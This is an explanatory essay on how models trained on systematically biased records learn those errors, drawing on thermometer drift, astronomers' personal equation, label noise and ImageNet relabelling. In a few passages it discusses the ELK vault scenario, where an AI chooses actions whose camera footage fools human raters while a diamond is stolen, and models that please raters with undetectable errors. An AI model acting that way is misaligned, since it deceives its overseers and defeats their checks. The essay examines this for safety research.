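# When models learn the systematic errors of recording instruments instead of the recorded quantity

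## Quantities, records and kinds of error

Machine-learning models learn from records such as thermometer logs, the labels people attach to photographs, official statistics, and the settled answers to forecasting questions. If these records are repeatedly wrong in the same way, a model can learn the error too. Astronomers were arguing about this problem two centuries ago, and it now affects how people judge AI systems whose answers they cannot check for themselves.

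A hypothetical weather station has logged the air temperature every hour for years. The staff replace its thermometer with one that reads 0.5 °C too warm, and nobody notices. An engineer then trains a model to predict the station's log from the air pressure, wind, cloud cover and date, and the model becomes very accurate. Later, when the air is at 20.0 °C, the thermometer and the model both give 20.5 °C. Has the model learned the temperature or the log?

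Checking the model against the log will not settle this, because the model matches the log almost perfectly. A model that gave the true 20.0 °C would look worse, because it would differ from the log by half a degree at every hour since the replacement.

Such replacements are common. In the 1980s, US weather stations moved from liquid-in-glass thermometers in wooden shelters to electronic sensors in small plastic shields. *Air Temperature Comparison between the MMTS and the USCRN Temperature Systems* (Hubbard, Lin and colleagues, 2004) cites an earlier analysis of about 1,100 stations, which found that the change of instruments, rather than any change in the weather, raised the average recorded daily minimum by 0.3 °C and lowered the average recorded maximum by 0.4 °C. The US National Weather Service counts changes as small as 0.1 °C per decade as significant in climate work.

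### Random and systematic error

The air temperature at the station at a given hour is the *measured quantity*, the thing in the world that people want the record to tell them about. The *record* is what an instrument, an annotator or an institution wrote down about it. Metrologists, the scientists of measurement, call the measured quantity the "measurand". Their standard dictionary, JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured". (JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology.) The error of a record is the recorded value minus a reference value, ideally the true one, and it has two parts:

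record = measured quantity + systematic error + random error

*Random error* varies without pattern and averages out over many records, while *systematic error* recurs under the same conditions and remains in the average. Suppose the air stays at 20.0 °C while the new thermometer takes five readings: 20.6, 20.4, 20.5, 20.7 and 20.3 °C. The first reading is 0.6 °C too high, of which 0.5 °C is systematic and 0.1 °C random. The average of all five is 20.5 °C. A thousand more readings would make the average more precise, but it would still be about 0.5 °C too high.

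JCGM counts an error as systematic if it stays constant or "varies in a predictable manner", and the errors of real instruments often vary this way. Hubbard and colleagues ran the electronic sensors in a Nebraska field for about a year beside a newer, fan-ventilated reference system. At night the older sensors read 0.4 °C too cold on average, but in strong sun and light wind they could read about 1 °C too warm. The error therefore depends on the sun, the wind and the temperature, and a model that receives those as inputs could learn it.

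Systematic errors come about in many ways. One is *drift*, which changes slowly with time as an instrument ages or its surroundings change. Liquid-in-glass thermometers, like all thermometers, drift with time and with the highest temperature of their use, according to NIST (2009), the US standards institute. A thermometer that creeps upward by a tenth of a degree a year leaves a warming trend in the log even if the climate stands still. (JCGM's *instrumental drift* entry is narrower: it covers changes in the instrument and leaves out its surroundings.)

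Rounding can also cause systematic error. A clerk who drops the fraction and records only whole degrees makes a summer log about half a degree too cold on average. If the clerk rounds to the nearest degree instead, the errors roughly cancel over many days with different temperatures. But a room that stays at 20.4 °C is recorded as 20 °C every time, so whether the error averages out depends on which readings are averaged.

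Coarse *spatial resolution* causes a similar error on a map. Spatial resolution is the smallest detail a gridded record can show. If each grid cell is 30 km wide, a valley and the ridge above it share one temperature, so the record is too warm for the ridge and too cold for the valley on most days.

Systematic error in human labels usually comes from a *labelling convention*, a habit or rule by which annotators choose one label where the facts allow several or call for another. Annotators who must give each photograph a single label might always choose the animal over the furniture, so that a dog on a sofa is labelled "dog" and never "sofa". JCGM's vocabulary reserves "measurement" for things that have a magnitude, which being a dog does not, but the distinction between random and systematic error still applies. A slip of the finger is a random error, while the preference for animals is a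 systematic one.

In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) surveyed the many meanings of "bias" in the field and found that the literature rarely mentioned bias from measurement errors. They took their definitions of instrument error and observer bias from a dictionary of epidemiology.

### The astronomer as an instrument

Even careful observers make systematic errors, though astronomers once thought care could prevent them. In the 1790s observers at Greenwich timed stars by the "eye-and-ear" method. The observer counted the one-second beats of a clock while a star moved across the telescope's view towards a vertical wire. He noted the star's distance from the wire on the beat before it crossed and on the beat after, and used the ratio of the two distances to estimate the moment of crossing to a tenth of a second. He repeated this for five wires and averaged the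 timings.

Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, believed that this gave results good to about a tenth of a second. In January 1796 he dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook, whose timings had come to differ from his own by 0.8 seconds. Mollon and Perkins (1996), in *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796*, re-examined the manuscript logs and found that Kinnebrook's timings scattered more than Maskelyne's, and that by the autumn of 1795 he was rounding most of them to the whole second. Maskelyne favoured the final digits 0, 2 and 3. We cannot tell from the logs which man was nearer the truth, because there is no outside standard to compare them with.

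The case of Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, the leading observer at Königsberg, suggests that hiring better observers than Kinnebrook, whom Mollon and Perkins thought no great observer, would not have solved the problem. *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007) traces the case through Bessel's letters and publications. In 1819 Bessel believed that an observer could train himself to time the crossings correctly, and that he had done so. Then he compared himself with colleagues. On average, Walbeck timed the stars 1.04 seconds later than Bessel did, and Argelander 1.22 seconds later. These gaps were ten times the precision that good observers claimed, and nobody could remove them by trying. By July 1823 Bessel was writing to a fellow astronomer that he surely did not observe correctly, that at least two of the other three did not either, and that it was impossible to tell who did.

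Bessel had already explained why such an error can stay hidden. In a paper published in 1820, he separated errors with countless accidental causes from errors whose causes act constantly. Only the first kind makes observations disagree with one another, and one can infer nothing about the size of the second kind from the size of the first. For example, a set of timings may agree closely even if every one is a second late.

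Simon Schaffer's *Astronomers Mark Time* (1988) reports that astronomers later called these differences between observers in the same situation the "personal equation". They handled it much as a modern weather service handles differences between thermometers. Nicolai, one of Bessel's correspondents, pointed out in 1821 that a constant personal error does no harm to a series of timings if one observer makes all of them. It matters when a second observer takes over partway through, just as it does when a station changes its thermometer. When the Australian observatories wanted accurate longitudes in 1883, they sent a young scientist, Pietro Baracchi, round the colonies to compare his timings with each chief observer's. Museums Victoria reports that typical differences were no more than a quarter to a third of a second, and the astronomers corrected for them. When the National Weather Service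 introduces a new sensor, it now asks for a similar comparison, with the old and new sensors running together for a period to measure the difference.

An annotator who labels images, or a rater who grades a chatbot's answers, is an instrument in this sense. Care and good faith reduce the random scatter in their judgments but may not reduce the personal equation, the systematic error particular to each person.

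### Innocent records, tampered records and records of something else

Nobody benefits from the thermometer's warm readings, and nobody has touched it since the staff installed it. An *innocent record* is one that nobody has altered or gamed, regardless of its systematic errors. It can mislead a model and its users as much as a forged record can.

Most of the thinking in AI safety about unreliable records started with tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos look best. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it. The search for good-looking videos produces this error, and does so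 exactly where people are least able to see it. Innocent errors arise instead from the physics of the sensor or the habits of the annotators, which makes them less dangerous in the worst case. They are also easier to overlook, because the usual precautions against tampering (locks, seals, asking who profits) don't reveal them.

In a third case, the instrument correctly measures a quantity other than the one the user wants, which can look like error but is not. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod whose length someone wants at 20 °C but measures in a room at 23 °C. Even a perfect ruler would give the length at 23 °C, so the remedy is to correct for temperature, not to use a better ruler. Likewise, a faultless airport thermometer is not in error when somebody uses its log for the city centre ten kilometres away. In machine learning, this mismatch usually arises when designers choose what the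 model is to predict, a source of trouble that Hellström and colleagues call "specification bias". The mismatch can be hard to distinguish from instrument error in practice, because the distinction depends on what the user wanted to know, which people often do not state.

### Grading by later observations

For a weather station, this is a calibration problem. It is harder for AI because people increasingly want answers they cannot check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out early on, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, that a model that learns by imitating people may reproduce their errors, and that a model that learns to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect.

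One way to avoid relying on human raters is to ask the model about the future and later compare its answer with what observers record. No human judge has to understand how the model reached its answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecasting question may have no true answer when it is asked, but will eventually have one.

Waiting for the outcome also keeps the model from seeing the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls it the gold standard to ask a forecaster about unresolved events and score the predictions once the outcomes are known. A faster method is to ask about past events and try to hide all information from after a chosen date, but later information tends to leak in, for instance through web documents with the wrong date on them. *ForeDreamer* (2026) describes two public tests that collect models'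 predictions before the events settle. FutureX takes its questions from web sources, and Prophet Arena takes them from prediction markets. Prophet Arena has a climate and weather category, so the thermometer example is not far from what these tests cover.

The same idea works for training. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gave the language model Qwen3-32B news articles up to a certain date and asked it for the probability of a later event. All the events were dated after the model's knowledge cutoff. A second, fixed model with access to later news decided whether each event had happened, and the first model's reward rose with the probability it had given the actual outcome. The training used 5,120 such questions and no human labels. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated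 probability and the outcome; lower is better) fell from 0.247 to 0.179, a large improvement.

A grade based on a single outcome is partly luck. A forecaster who gives a one-in-six chance of rolling a six has the right probability but still loses points when a six comes up. Over many questions this luck averages out, as random error does.

A systematic error in the later record does not average out. Suppose a model predicts on Monday what the temperature will be at noon on Tuesday, and the prediction is checked against Tuesday's log. Nothing has leaked, but the log is still half a degree too warm because Tuesday's reading comes from the same thermometer as last year's. Turtel and colleagues argue that since their second model, which judges the outcomes, never sees the forecasts, its mistakes "introduce noise but do not induce endogenous reward signals". They are right on the important point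 that the model they train cannot earn reward by influencing its judge. But only random mistakes are noise. If the judge misreads some type of event the same way every time, the model can learn the misreading, and the paper lists possible biases in its automated pipeline among its limitations.

Christiano and colleagues call the part of a model that answers questions about the world a *reporter*. A *truthful reporter* states its best estimate of the measured quantity, while a *record predictor* states what the record will show. A record predictor is fine when the question is about the record, and a single model may well be able to do both jobs. The concern is that people may mistake a record predictor for a truthful reporter.

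The vault has a corresponding pair of reporters. One translates the model's inferences about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Christiano and colleagues observed that if the people who label the training examples ever make a mistake, training will favor the second reporter, which copies the mistake. They left that case to an appendix because they thought choosing between the two reporters was already hard with perfect labels. The weather station's labels are far from perfect. Before the staff changed the thermometer, a truthful reporter and a record predictor would have given the same answers. Since then their answers have differed by half a degree, and the record predictor's answers have matched the log better every hour.

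## What a learner converges to when its records are systematically wrong

The record predictor's better score against the warm thermometer's log reflects a general result. A few lines of algebra show that, given enough records, a model trained to match them will learn the measured quantity plus the systematic error.

### The best answer under squared error

Write R for the record and x for everything the model can see, such as the air pressure, wind, cloud cover and date. Then

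R = q(x) + b(x) + e

Here q(x) is the best possible estimate of the temperature from x, and b(x) is the systematic error under those conditions, for example 0.5 °C. The remaining term, e, is the thermometer's random error plus any variation in the air temperature that x does not predict. It averages zero for every x.

Engineers often train such a model on squared error. For each x the model gives a number z and pays a penalty of (z − R)². A flexible enough network can in theory solve this problem separately for each input, as Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018), in *Noise2Noise*, point out. So we can hold x fixed and look for the z with the smallest average penalty. Writing E[ ] for the average over many records with the same x,

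E[(z − R)²] = z² − 2z·E[R] + E[R²]

The slope of this curve is 2z − 2E[R], which is negative below z = E[R], zero there and positive above it. That point is therefore the only minimum, and since e averages zero,

best z = E[R] = q(x) + b(x)

The result is old and does not depend on neural networks. *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (Tinits and Mann, 2025) goes through the same steps for computer-generated images. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) uses the same optimum for prediction in general.

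The penalty can also be written as

E[(z − R)²] = (z − q(x) − b(x))² + variance of e

A truthful reporter outputs z = q(x), so its average penalty is b(x)² higher than the record predictor's. Suppose e has a standard deviation of 2 °C and the thermometer reads 0.5 °C too warm. The record predictor's average penalty is 4.00 and the truthful reporter's is 4.25. On a single reading, random variation is much larger than this difference, but over 10,000 readings the average gap of 0.25 has a standard error of only 0.02, so training will reliably favour the record predictor.

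More readings reduce the random error in the average but not its bias. If the air is at 20.0 °C, the average of n readings has a standard error of 2/√n °C, which is 0.2 °C for 100 readings, 0.02 °C for 10,000 and 0.002 °C for a million. But the average converges to 20.5 °C, so its typical distance from the true temperature falls only from 0.54 °C at 100 readings to 0.50 °C at 10,000, and barely changes after that.

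More readings make the stated uncertainty more misleading. With ten readings, a 95% interval extends about 1.2 °C either side of the average and will usually include the true 20.0 °C. With 10,000 readings, it extends 0.04 °C either side and will practically never include the true temperature.

By the same algebra, random error in the records does no lasting harm. Lehtinen and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from photographs. The target is normally a clean version of the noisy input, but they used a second noisy version instead. Output quality was 31.61 decibels, compared with 31.63 for clean targets (higher is better). Because the noise in the targets averaged to zero, the network learned to produce clean pictures without any clean targets.

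When Lehtinen and colleagues covered parts of the pictures with random text, the errors no longer averaged to zero, and squared error pulled the output towards the average colour of the text, a medium grey. They fixed this by switching to absolute error, which is smallest at the median of the records instead of the mean. The median works here because each pixel keeps its original colour more often than not. It would not help with the thermometer, because every reading is half a degree too warm, so the median is off by as much as the mean.

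Random error can also become systematic error when it is recorded. If a thermometer's scale stops at 0 °C, the air is at exactly 0 °C, and the random error is equally likely to be +2 or −2 °C, the log will contain 2s and 0s, with an average of 1 °C. Tinits and Mann analyse the general problem, which is that the average of a transformed record usually differs from the transform of the average. They also found transformations that add very little bias, so processing the records is not always harmful, but its effect has to be checked.

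### Whether the model can see the instrument

Suppose 60% of the readings in the station's log come from the old thermometer, which was accurate, and 40% from the new one, which reads 0.5 °C too warm. If nothing in x indicates which thermometer made a reading, the best the model can do is learn the average offset, 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 °C. Its predictions will then always be 0.2 °C too warm, which puts them 0.2 °C above the old thermometer's readings and 0.3 °C below the new one's.

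Gruber and colleagues show more generally that when a variable that affects the outcome is missing, the best prediction is a weighted average over its possible values, with weights that can depend on x. For example, if 80% of coastal stations but only 20% of inland ones have the warm thermometer, a model given the location but not the thermometer type will learn an offset of 0.4 °C at the coast and 0.1 °C inland. Its map will then show the coast as 0.3 °C too warm relative to the interior, and readers might well attribute this error to a real effect of the sea.

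If the model's inputs identify which thermometer made each reading, it learns each thermometer's offset separately. The engineer's model could do this because its inputs included the date, and the staff changed the thermometer on a particular day. Such a model fits the log better than one that averages the offsets, and it reproduces the current thermometer's error in full.

If the thermometer is an explicit input, however, the engineer can use the model to predict that the old one would have read 20.0 °C today. This helps only if she knows that the old thermometer was accurate. From the log, she can tell only that the two differ by half a degree. Bessel's comparisons with Walbeck and Argelander similarly gave him little more than the differences between observers.

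The same goes for annotators and their personal equations. Gruber and colleagues note that including these differences in the model could reduce its uncertainty. Estimating them takes many labels from each annotator. If annotators choose which images to label, a model that ignores who labelled what may be biased, just as the weather map was.

### Labels: 90% or 50%

A label cannot be half a degree off. It is right or wrong, and this changes the arithmetic.

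An image classifier usually gives a probability for each class, and the usual training loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often each label occurs on similar images. The model then answers with the most common label, so it is right whenever the true class is the most common label, even if most labels are wrong.

Suppose there are C classes, the image leaves no doubt about the true one, and a fraction ε of the labels are wrong. If the errors spread evenly over the other classes, the true class gets a share of 1 − ε and each wrong class gets ε/(C − 1). The true class stays ahead while

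1 − ε > ε/(C − 1), which means ε < (C − 1)/C

For ten classes the limit is 90%. At an error rate of 85%, the true class still has 15% of the labels and each wrong class has about 9.4%. With a thousand classes the limit is 99.9%.

If all the errors go to a single wrong class, the true class remains the most common label only while 1 − ε > ε, so the limit on the error rate ε is 50% however many classes there are. For errors spread evenly over s wrong classes, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) give a limit of s/(s + 1) in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, which is 67% for two wrong classes and 83% for five.

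These limits assume a clear image. Suppose a blurry one has a 60% chance of being a wolf and a 40% chance of being a dog. If annotators label 20% of wolves "dog" and never make the opposite mistake, "wolf" gets 48% of the labels on such images and "dog" gets 52%, so a one-way error rate of 20% is enough to change the answer from wolf to dog. Evenly spread errors don't do this, because they shrink the gaps between the classes without changing their order.

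Even below the limits, the model's probabilities reflect how often a label is recorded, not how often it is true. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, and the person who fills in the records gets 5% of cases wrong at random, in both directions. The records will then show the disease in 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8% of patients, and a model trained on them will learn a risk more than three times too high. Although sick and healthy patients are mislabelled at the same rate, the errors do not cancel because there are far more healthy patients than sick ones. Gruber and colleagues show that for two classes the bias equals the probability of a false yes minus the probability of a false no, and that a larger sample does not reduce it.

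### Shifted labels and random labels

Experiments support these limits. Oyen and colleagues corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained classifiers with several methods designed to cope with bad labels. One of these methods, CleanLab, removes suspicious examples before training. When all the errors in a class went to one other class, accuracy on correct labels fell from 83.4% with 40% of the labels wrong to 21.7% with 60% wrong. When the errors were spread over five other classes, it fell only from 86.7% to 81.7%. These results match the formula, which puts the collapse at 50% in the first case and above 60% in the second.

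For a more direct comparison, Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained the same image classifier, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In one set of runs, they replaced some labels with a random wrong class. In the other, they used the next class in the list, so every mislabeled class-3 image was labeled class 4. They kept the amount of correctly labeled training data constant and added mislabeled data to it. The table gives the accuracy on correct labels.

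| Share of labels wrong | CIFAR-10, random class | CIFAR-10, next class | CIFAR-100, random class | CIFAR-100, next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% | 61.7% | 33.4% |

When up to a third of the labels were wrong, shifted labels did about as much harm as random ones, or less. Small gaps mean little, because the two columns for each data set differ by one to three points even with no wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, performance collapsed in the shifted runs.

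Peng and Jin explain the collapse by how wrong labels affect training. Random errors push the network in many directions and cancel, while shifted ones all push it the same way. The counting argument also predicts roughly how far accuracy falls. When 50% of labels are shifted, the true class and the next class are equally common, so a perfect learner of the labels can only guess between them. It would score about half the clean accuracy, or 47% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on CIFAR-100. The measured values are a little lower. Above 50%, a perfect learner would give the next class every time.

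Accuracy also falls in the random columns, by ten points on CIFAR-10, although 50% is far below the 90% limit. The limits assume unlimited data, and CIFAR-10 is small. Peng and Jin found that on the full ImageNet collection, which has 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes, making half the labels random lowered accuracy only from 73.8% to 71.1% for the same amount of training.

Language models show the same vote-splitting. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one false rule, the smallest model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one in 47% of comparisons. When each wrong solution followed one of two false rules, picked at random, the share rose to 79%, and with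 ten rules it was 90%.

The jump occurred because the wrong answers split their share of the probability among themselves, which left each one less probable than the correct answer. When Krestnikov added up the probability of all the possible wrong answers, the correct answer's share of the total had not risen. It was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The jump therefore doesn't show that the model had got better at recognising correct mathematics, though an earlier version of the paper treated it as the main evidence for a preference for truth.

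By this stricter measure, a model of 86 million parameters still showed a modest preference for correct answers over random errors (59.0%, where copying the training frequencies would give 50%). The same model showed no preference for correct answers over a single consistent false rule (48.8%). One differently built false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in a solution, was an exception (55.6%).

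Krestnikov also ran a test that resembles the choice between a hidden and a visible thermometer. In one set of training texts, each wrong answer was off by a random amount. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the amount, so the model could learn the error. For models of 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when the error was unpredictable and 43.4% when it was predictable, and the gap persisted up to 3 billion parameters. Even with the predictable error, the correct answer still had a 65% share when compared only with the wrong answer that the rule produced. Krestnikov warns that the lower share may partly reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false rule.

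### A small error rate in the wrong place

All these limits apply to images of one sort. An overall error rate can hide them completely.

Suppose 3% of the images in a collection show school buses, and annotators label 80% of those "passenger car" but make no other mistakes. Only 2.4% of all labels are wrong (0.03 × 0.80), but a picture of a school bus is four times as likely to be labeled "passenger car" as "school bus". The most accurate predictor of the labels is therefore wrong on every school bus.

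The record predictor also scores higher in testing than a model that recognises school buses. It agrees with the labels on the 97% of images that show other things and on the mislabelled school buses, for a total of 99.4%. A model that identifies every image correctly agrees with only 97.6% of the labels, so choosing the model with the higher score means choosing the one that never recognises a school bus.

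Oyen and colleagues tested this kind of concentration on artificial data consisting of points on a plane in up to ten classes. They compared errors spread evenly with errors concentrated on points well inside a class, where the true class should be easiest to tell. Concentrated errors lowered accuracy significantly when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, far below the limits for evenly spread errors. The researchers conclude that the many tests that assign errors without regard to the input overestimate how well models tolerate wrong labels. Real annotators seldom err evenly, since some images are harder than others and some rules apply only to some images.

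### Errors that keep the order

An error that affects every record can be harmless for some uses. The warm thermometer reads too high every day, but its log still shows which of two days was warmer. A model trained on that log could pick the warmest day of the month but would be bad at predicting frost.

A similar thing happens with reward models, which developers train to score a chatbot's answers the way human raters would. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained one on pairs of answers that raters had compared on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). They then corrupted the ratings by moving them one step up or down. With every rating moved, the model still ranked 84.6% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 84.3% with the original ratings. With fewer ratings moved, it scored between 80.8%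 and 82.9%. When they replaced every rating with a random one, the score fell to 53.2%, close to guessing.

Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-step change a "systematic shift" and credit the result to their method, which learns from the data where one level of preference ends and the next begins. A simpler explanation is that the ratings moved up or down with equal probability, so most of this error is random and averages out. A rating of +1 becomes 0 or +2, and its average stays at +1. Only the averages at the ends of the scale change, since a +3 can stay at +3 or drop to +2, for an average of +2.5. The averages therefore keep their order. One step also cannot reverse a preference. At most, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The experiment does not show what would happen if raters all erred in the same direction.

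An offset keeps two cases in order as long as it differs between them by less than their true values do. A constant offset always meets this requirement, but one that varies with conditions may not. Suppose a sunny, still day reaches 20.0 °C and a windy, overcast one reaches 20.5 °C. An electronic sensor like those in Nebraska, about 1 °C too warm in such sun, could record 21.0 °C for the first and 20.5 °C for the second, making the cooler day appear warmer.

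Raters can produce the same reversal. If they scored the longer answer two steps too high, it would win every comparison in which the shorter answer was slightly better. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to prefer length, and more ratings would make it do so more reliably.

### Why records alone cannot separate the two

Could a cleverer method, with enough records, work out which part of q(x) + b(x) is temperature and which is thermometer? It could not, and the proof is short. Take any function h(x) and define

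q′(x) = q(x) + h(x) and b′(x) = b(x) − h(x)

Then q′(x) + b′(x) + e = q(x) + b(x) + e, so every record stays the same. Suppose the temperature is q and the error is b in one world, and they are q′ and b′ in another. A method that uses only inputs and records gets the same data in both worlds, so it must give the same answer. If that answer is right in the first world, it is wrong by h(x) in the second.

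With h = 0.5 °C, the log fits three cases equally well: air at 20.0 °C and a thermometer that reads 0.5 °C too warm, air at 20.5 °C and a perfect thermometer, and air at 25 °C and a thermometer that reads 4.5 °C too cold. We dismiss the third only because of what we already know about thermometers. Holding back part of the log for testing does not help tell the cases apart.

Labels have the same problem. In a group of similar images, 80% might be labelled "passenger car" and 20% "school bus". The images could all be school buses, with 80% mislabelled; all cars, with 20% mislabelled; or a mixture of cars and buses that look alike, with every label correct. More generally, Oyen and colleagues write that label errors usually cannot be told apart from other sources of uncertainty, such as overlapping classes.

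Choosing between explanations that fit the records equally well requires an added assumption, which can be about the instrument or the weather. If the engineer knows that the old thermometer was accurate and that a thermometer's offset does not change with the weather, she can get q from the old readings and the new thermometer's offset from the new ones. Alternatively, she can assume that the climate does not usually jump in a single day. The log jumps by half a degree on the day the staff changed the thermometer, so the new thermometer probably caused the jump. She then knows how much the two thermometers differ, but not which one is right.

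Methods that learn from labels often assume that most labels are correct for every kind of image. Under that assumption, the group above would be treated as cars, which is wrong if they were school buses. Other methods assume that annotators confuse two classes at the same rate whatever the image looks like, or that some images belong to one class beyond doubt. Oyen and colleagues list several guarantees that depend on such conditions and found that performance drops suddenly rather than gradually when the conditions fail.

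Trained networks sometimes miss the optimum in a helpful direction, but there is only weak evidence that a bias towards simple explanations is the reason. Such a bias would lead a network towards the facts if they were simpler than the errors. Krestnikov tested this by making a false rule more and more complicated, so that a model had to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers to reproduce it. If simplicity were decisive, the share of correct answers should have risen as the false rule became more complicated. In the largest model tested this way, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively.

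New information can also help. One source is several records of the same thing, if their errors differ. Another is a set of *trusted labels*, which are scarce and costly but which people believe to be free of the systematic error. A few hundred correctly labelled pictures of school buses would expose the mistake, even though the overall error rate is only 2.4%.

Trusted labels are records too, and trusting them assumes that their systematic error, b(x), is zero. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends that researchers who use language models as annotators have a "gold" subset of such labels, ideally made by experts, but warns that even a carefully made subset may contain errors. If the experts follow the same mistaken convention as the ordinary annotators, the two sets of labels will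 agree, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

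## Annotators' conventions learned as facts

Researchers have studied annotators' shared conventions most thoroughly in ImageNet, the collection of photographs in a thousand classes that Peng and Jin used for one of their tests. Since 2020, several teams have relabelled the 50,000 pictures usually used to test models, which lets researchers compare what models learned from the original labels with what the pictures show.

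### How ImageNet got its labels

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet was labeled. ImageNet's creators took their classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They searched for each class's name and synonyms on several search engines, in several languages, and also tried adding the name of the parent class ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"). The search term became the proposed label. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a description of that one class and a grid of the pictures found. They ticked every picture that contained an object of the class, regardless of what else it showed. A picture entered the collection if a convincing majority ticked it.

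So no worker ever chose a label. They accepted or rejected the one on offer, without knowing what the other 999 classes were.

Every picture has a single label, however many things it shows. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it is labelled "monitor" or "desk" depending on which of those search terms returned it. Tsipras and colleagues found objects from two or more classes in over a fifth of the pictures. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and put the share at a third.

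Some ImageNet classes are also near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook". Within each pair, a picture's label depends on which search found it rather than on the object it shows.

Workers also accepted labels that look wrong next to a better one, such as "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus. (The percentages for school buses in the previous section were invented, but this mistake is real.) When Tsipras and colleagues repeated the workers' task with other labels, people ticked some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the pictures. When people saw the candidates together and had to choose, they settled on far fewer labels.

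### New labels for the old pictures

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) asked whether higher scores on ImageNet's labels still meant better recognition. They needed labels that did not depend on a search term, but a person can't consider a thousand classes at once, so they had models propose a shortlist for each picture. Five computer-vision experts labelled 256 pictures as a standard, which the researchers used to choose six of 19 models. The six models' proposals included 97% of the correct labels, at about seven proposals per picture. The original label always stayed on the shortlist. If all the models agreed with it, the researchers accepted it without further checks, which left 24,889 pictures for people to judge.

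Five raters saw each of these pictures with up to eight candidate labels and answered yes, no or maybe for each label. To combine the answers, Beyer and colleagues used a 1979 method that estimates each rater's error rates, similar to the astronomers' personal equation. For animals, which non-experts often confuse, they counted the original label as a sixth rater. The new set, ReaL ("Reassessed Labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which ended up with no label. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of a picture's labels.

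This design would have missed any mistake that all six models had learned, because they would have agreed with the original label and no rater would have seen the picture. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) also notes that ReaL can miss errors that no model proposed.

Beyer and colleagues then sorted their models by accuracy on the original labels. In the weaker half, broadly the older models, each extra percentage point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL. In the stronger half, it came with only 0.51. The smaller gain would make sense if the stronger models improved partly by predicting which of several correct labels the search had attached. It could also have other explanations. For example, ReaL's raters were not experts, so a model that got better at telling terriers apart might have scored only slightly higher on ReaL.

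The two best single models agreed with ReaL 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than the original labels did (90.0%). A model can average out many of the workers' random errors and still learn their conventions, as the algebra in the previous section predicts.

### Beating the unbiased oracle

Beyer and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the models with an "unbiased oracle", an imaginary guesser that knows all the correct labels for a picture and names one at random. They used only pictures whose original label was among the correct ones, to exclude outright mislabelling. They also kept only 253 classes in which the oracle scores below 90%, and left out the animal classes that raters find hard to tell apart. The table shows how often the oracle and two models matched the original label in five of these classes. VGG16 is a network from 2014, and Noisy Student was among the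 best in 2020.

| Original label | Unbiased oracle | VGG16 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 97.6% |
| muzzle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 93.2% |
| swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 100.0% |

A picture of a desk with a desktop computer, a monitor and a keyboard on it has four correct labels, but ImageNet's procedure recorded only one. Each label had some probability of being the one recorded, given the picture. A model that must give a single answer matches the record with the probability of the label it picks, so it can do no better than the largest of the four probabilities.

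If the procedure had no preference, each p would be 1/4, and no model could match the recorded label on more than a quarter of such pictures in the long run. Knowing more about computers would not help, because all four answers are true. A model can do better only if there is a labelling convention, meaning that the four chances are unequal, and the model has learned from the training labels which chance is largest.

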